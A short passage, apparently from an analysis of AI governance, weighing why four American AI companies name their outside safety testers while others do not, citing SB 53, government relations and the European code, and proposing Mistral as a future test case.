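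The need for outside expertise probably doesn't explain this pattern on its own. xAI had as much to learn from specialists as Meta did, and open developers needed early warnings more than closed ones did. The pattern fits better with a combination of law, relations with Western governments and safety staff who know which outsiders to call. The four companies that named their testers are all American-owned, have established safety teams and are large enough for SB 53 to apply.

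Nine companies are too few to separate these causes, because the same four have nearly all the advantages. Mistral could provide a clearer test. It is much smaller than the American companies and has no known testing agreement with the US government, but it has signed the European code, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. If Mistral names outside evaluators for its next flagship model, European law will be the most likely reason.
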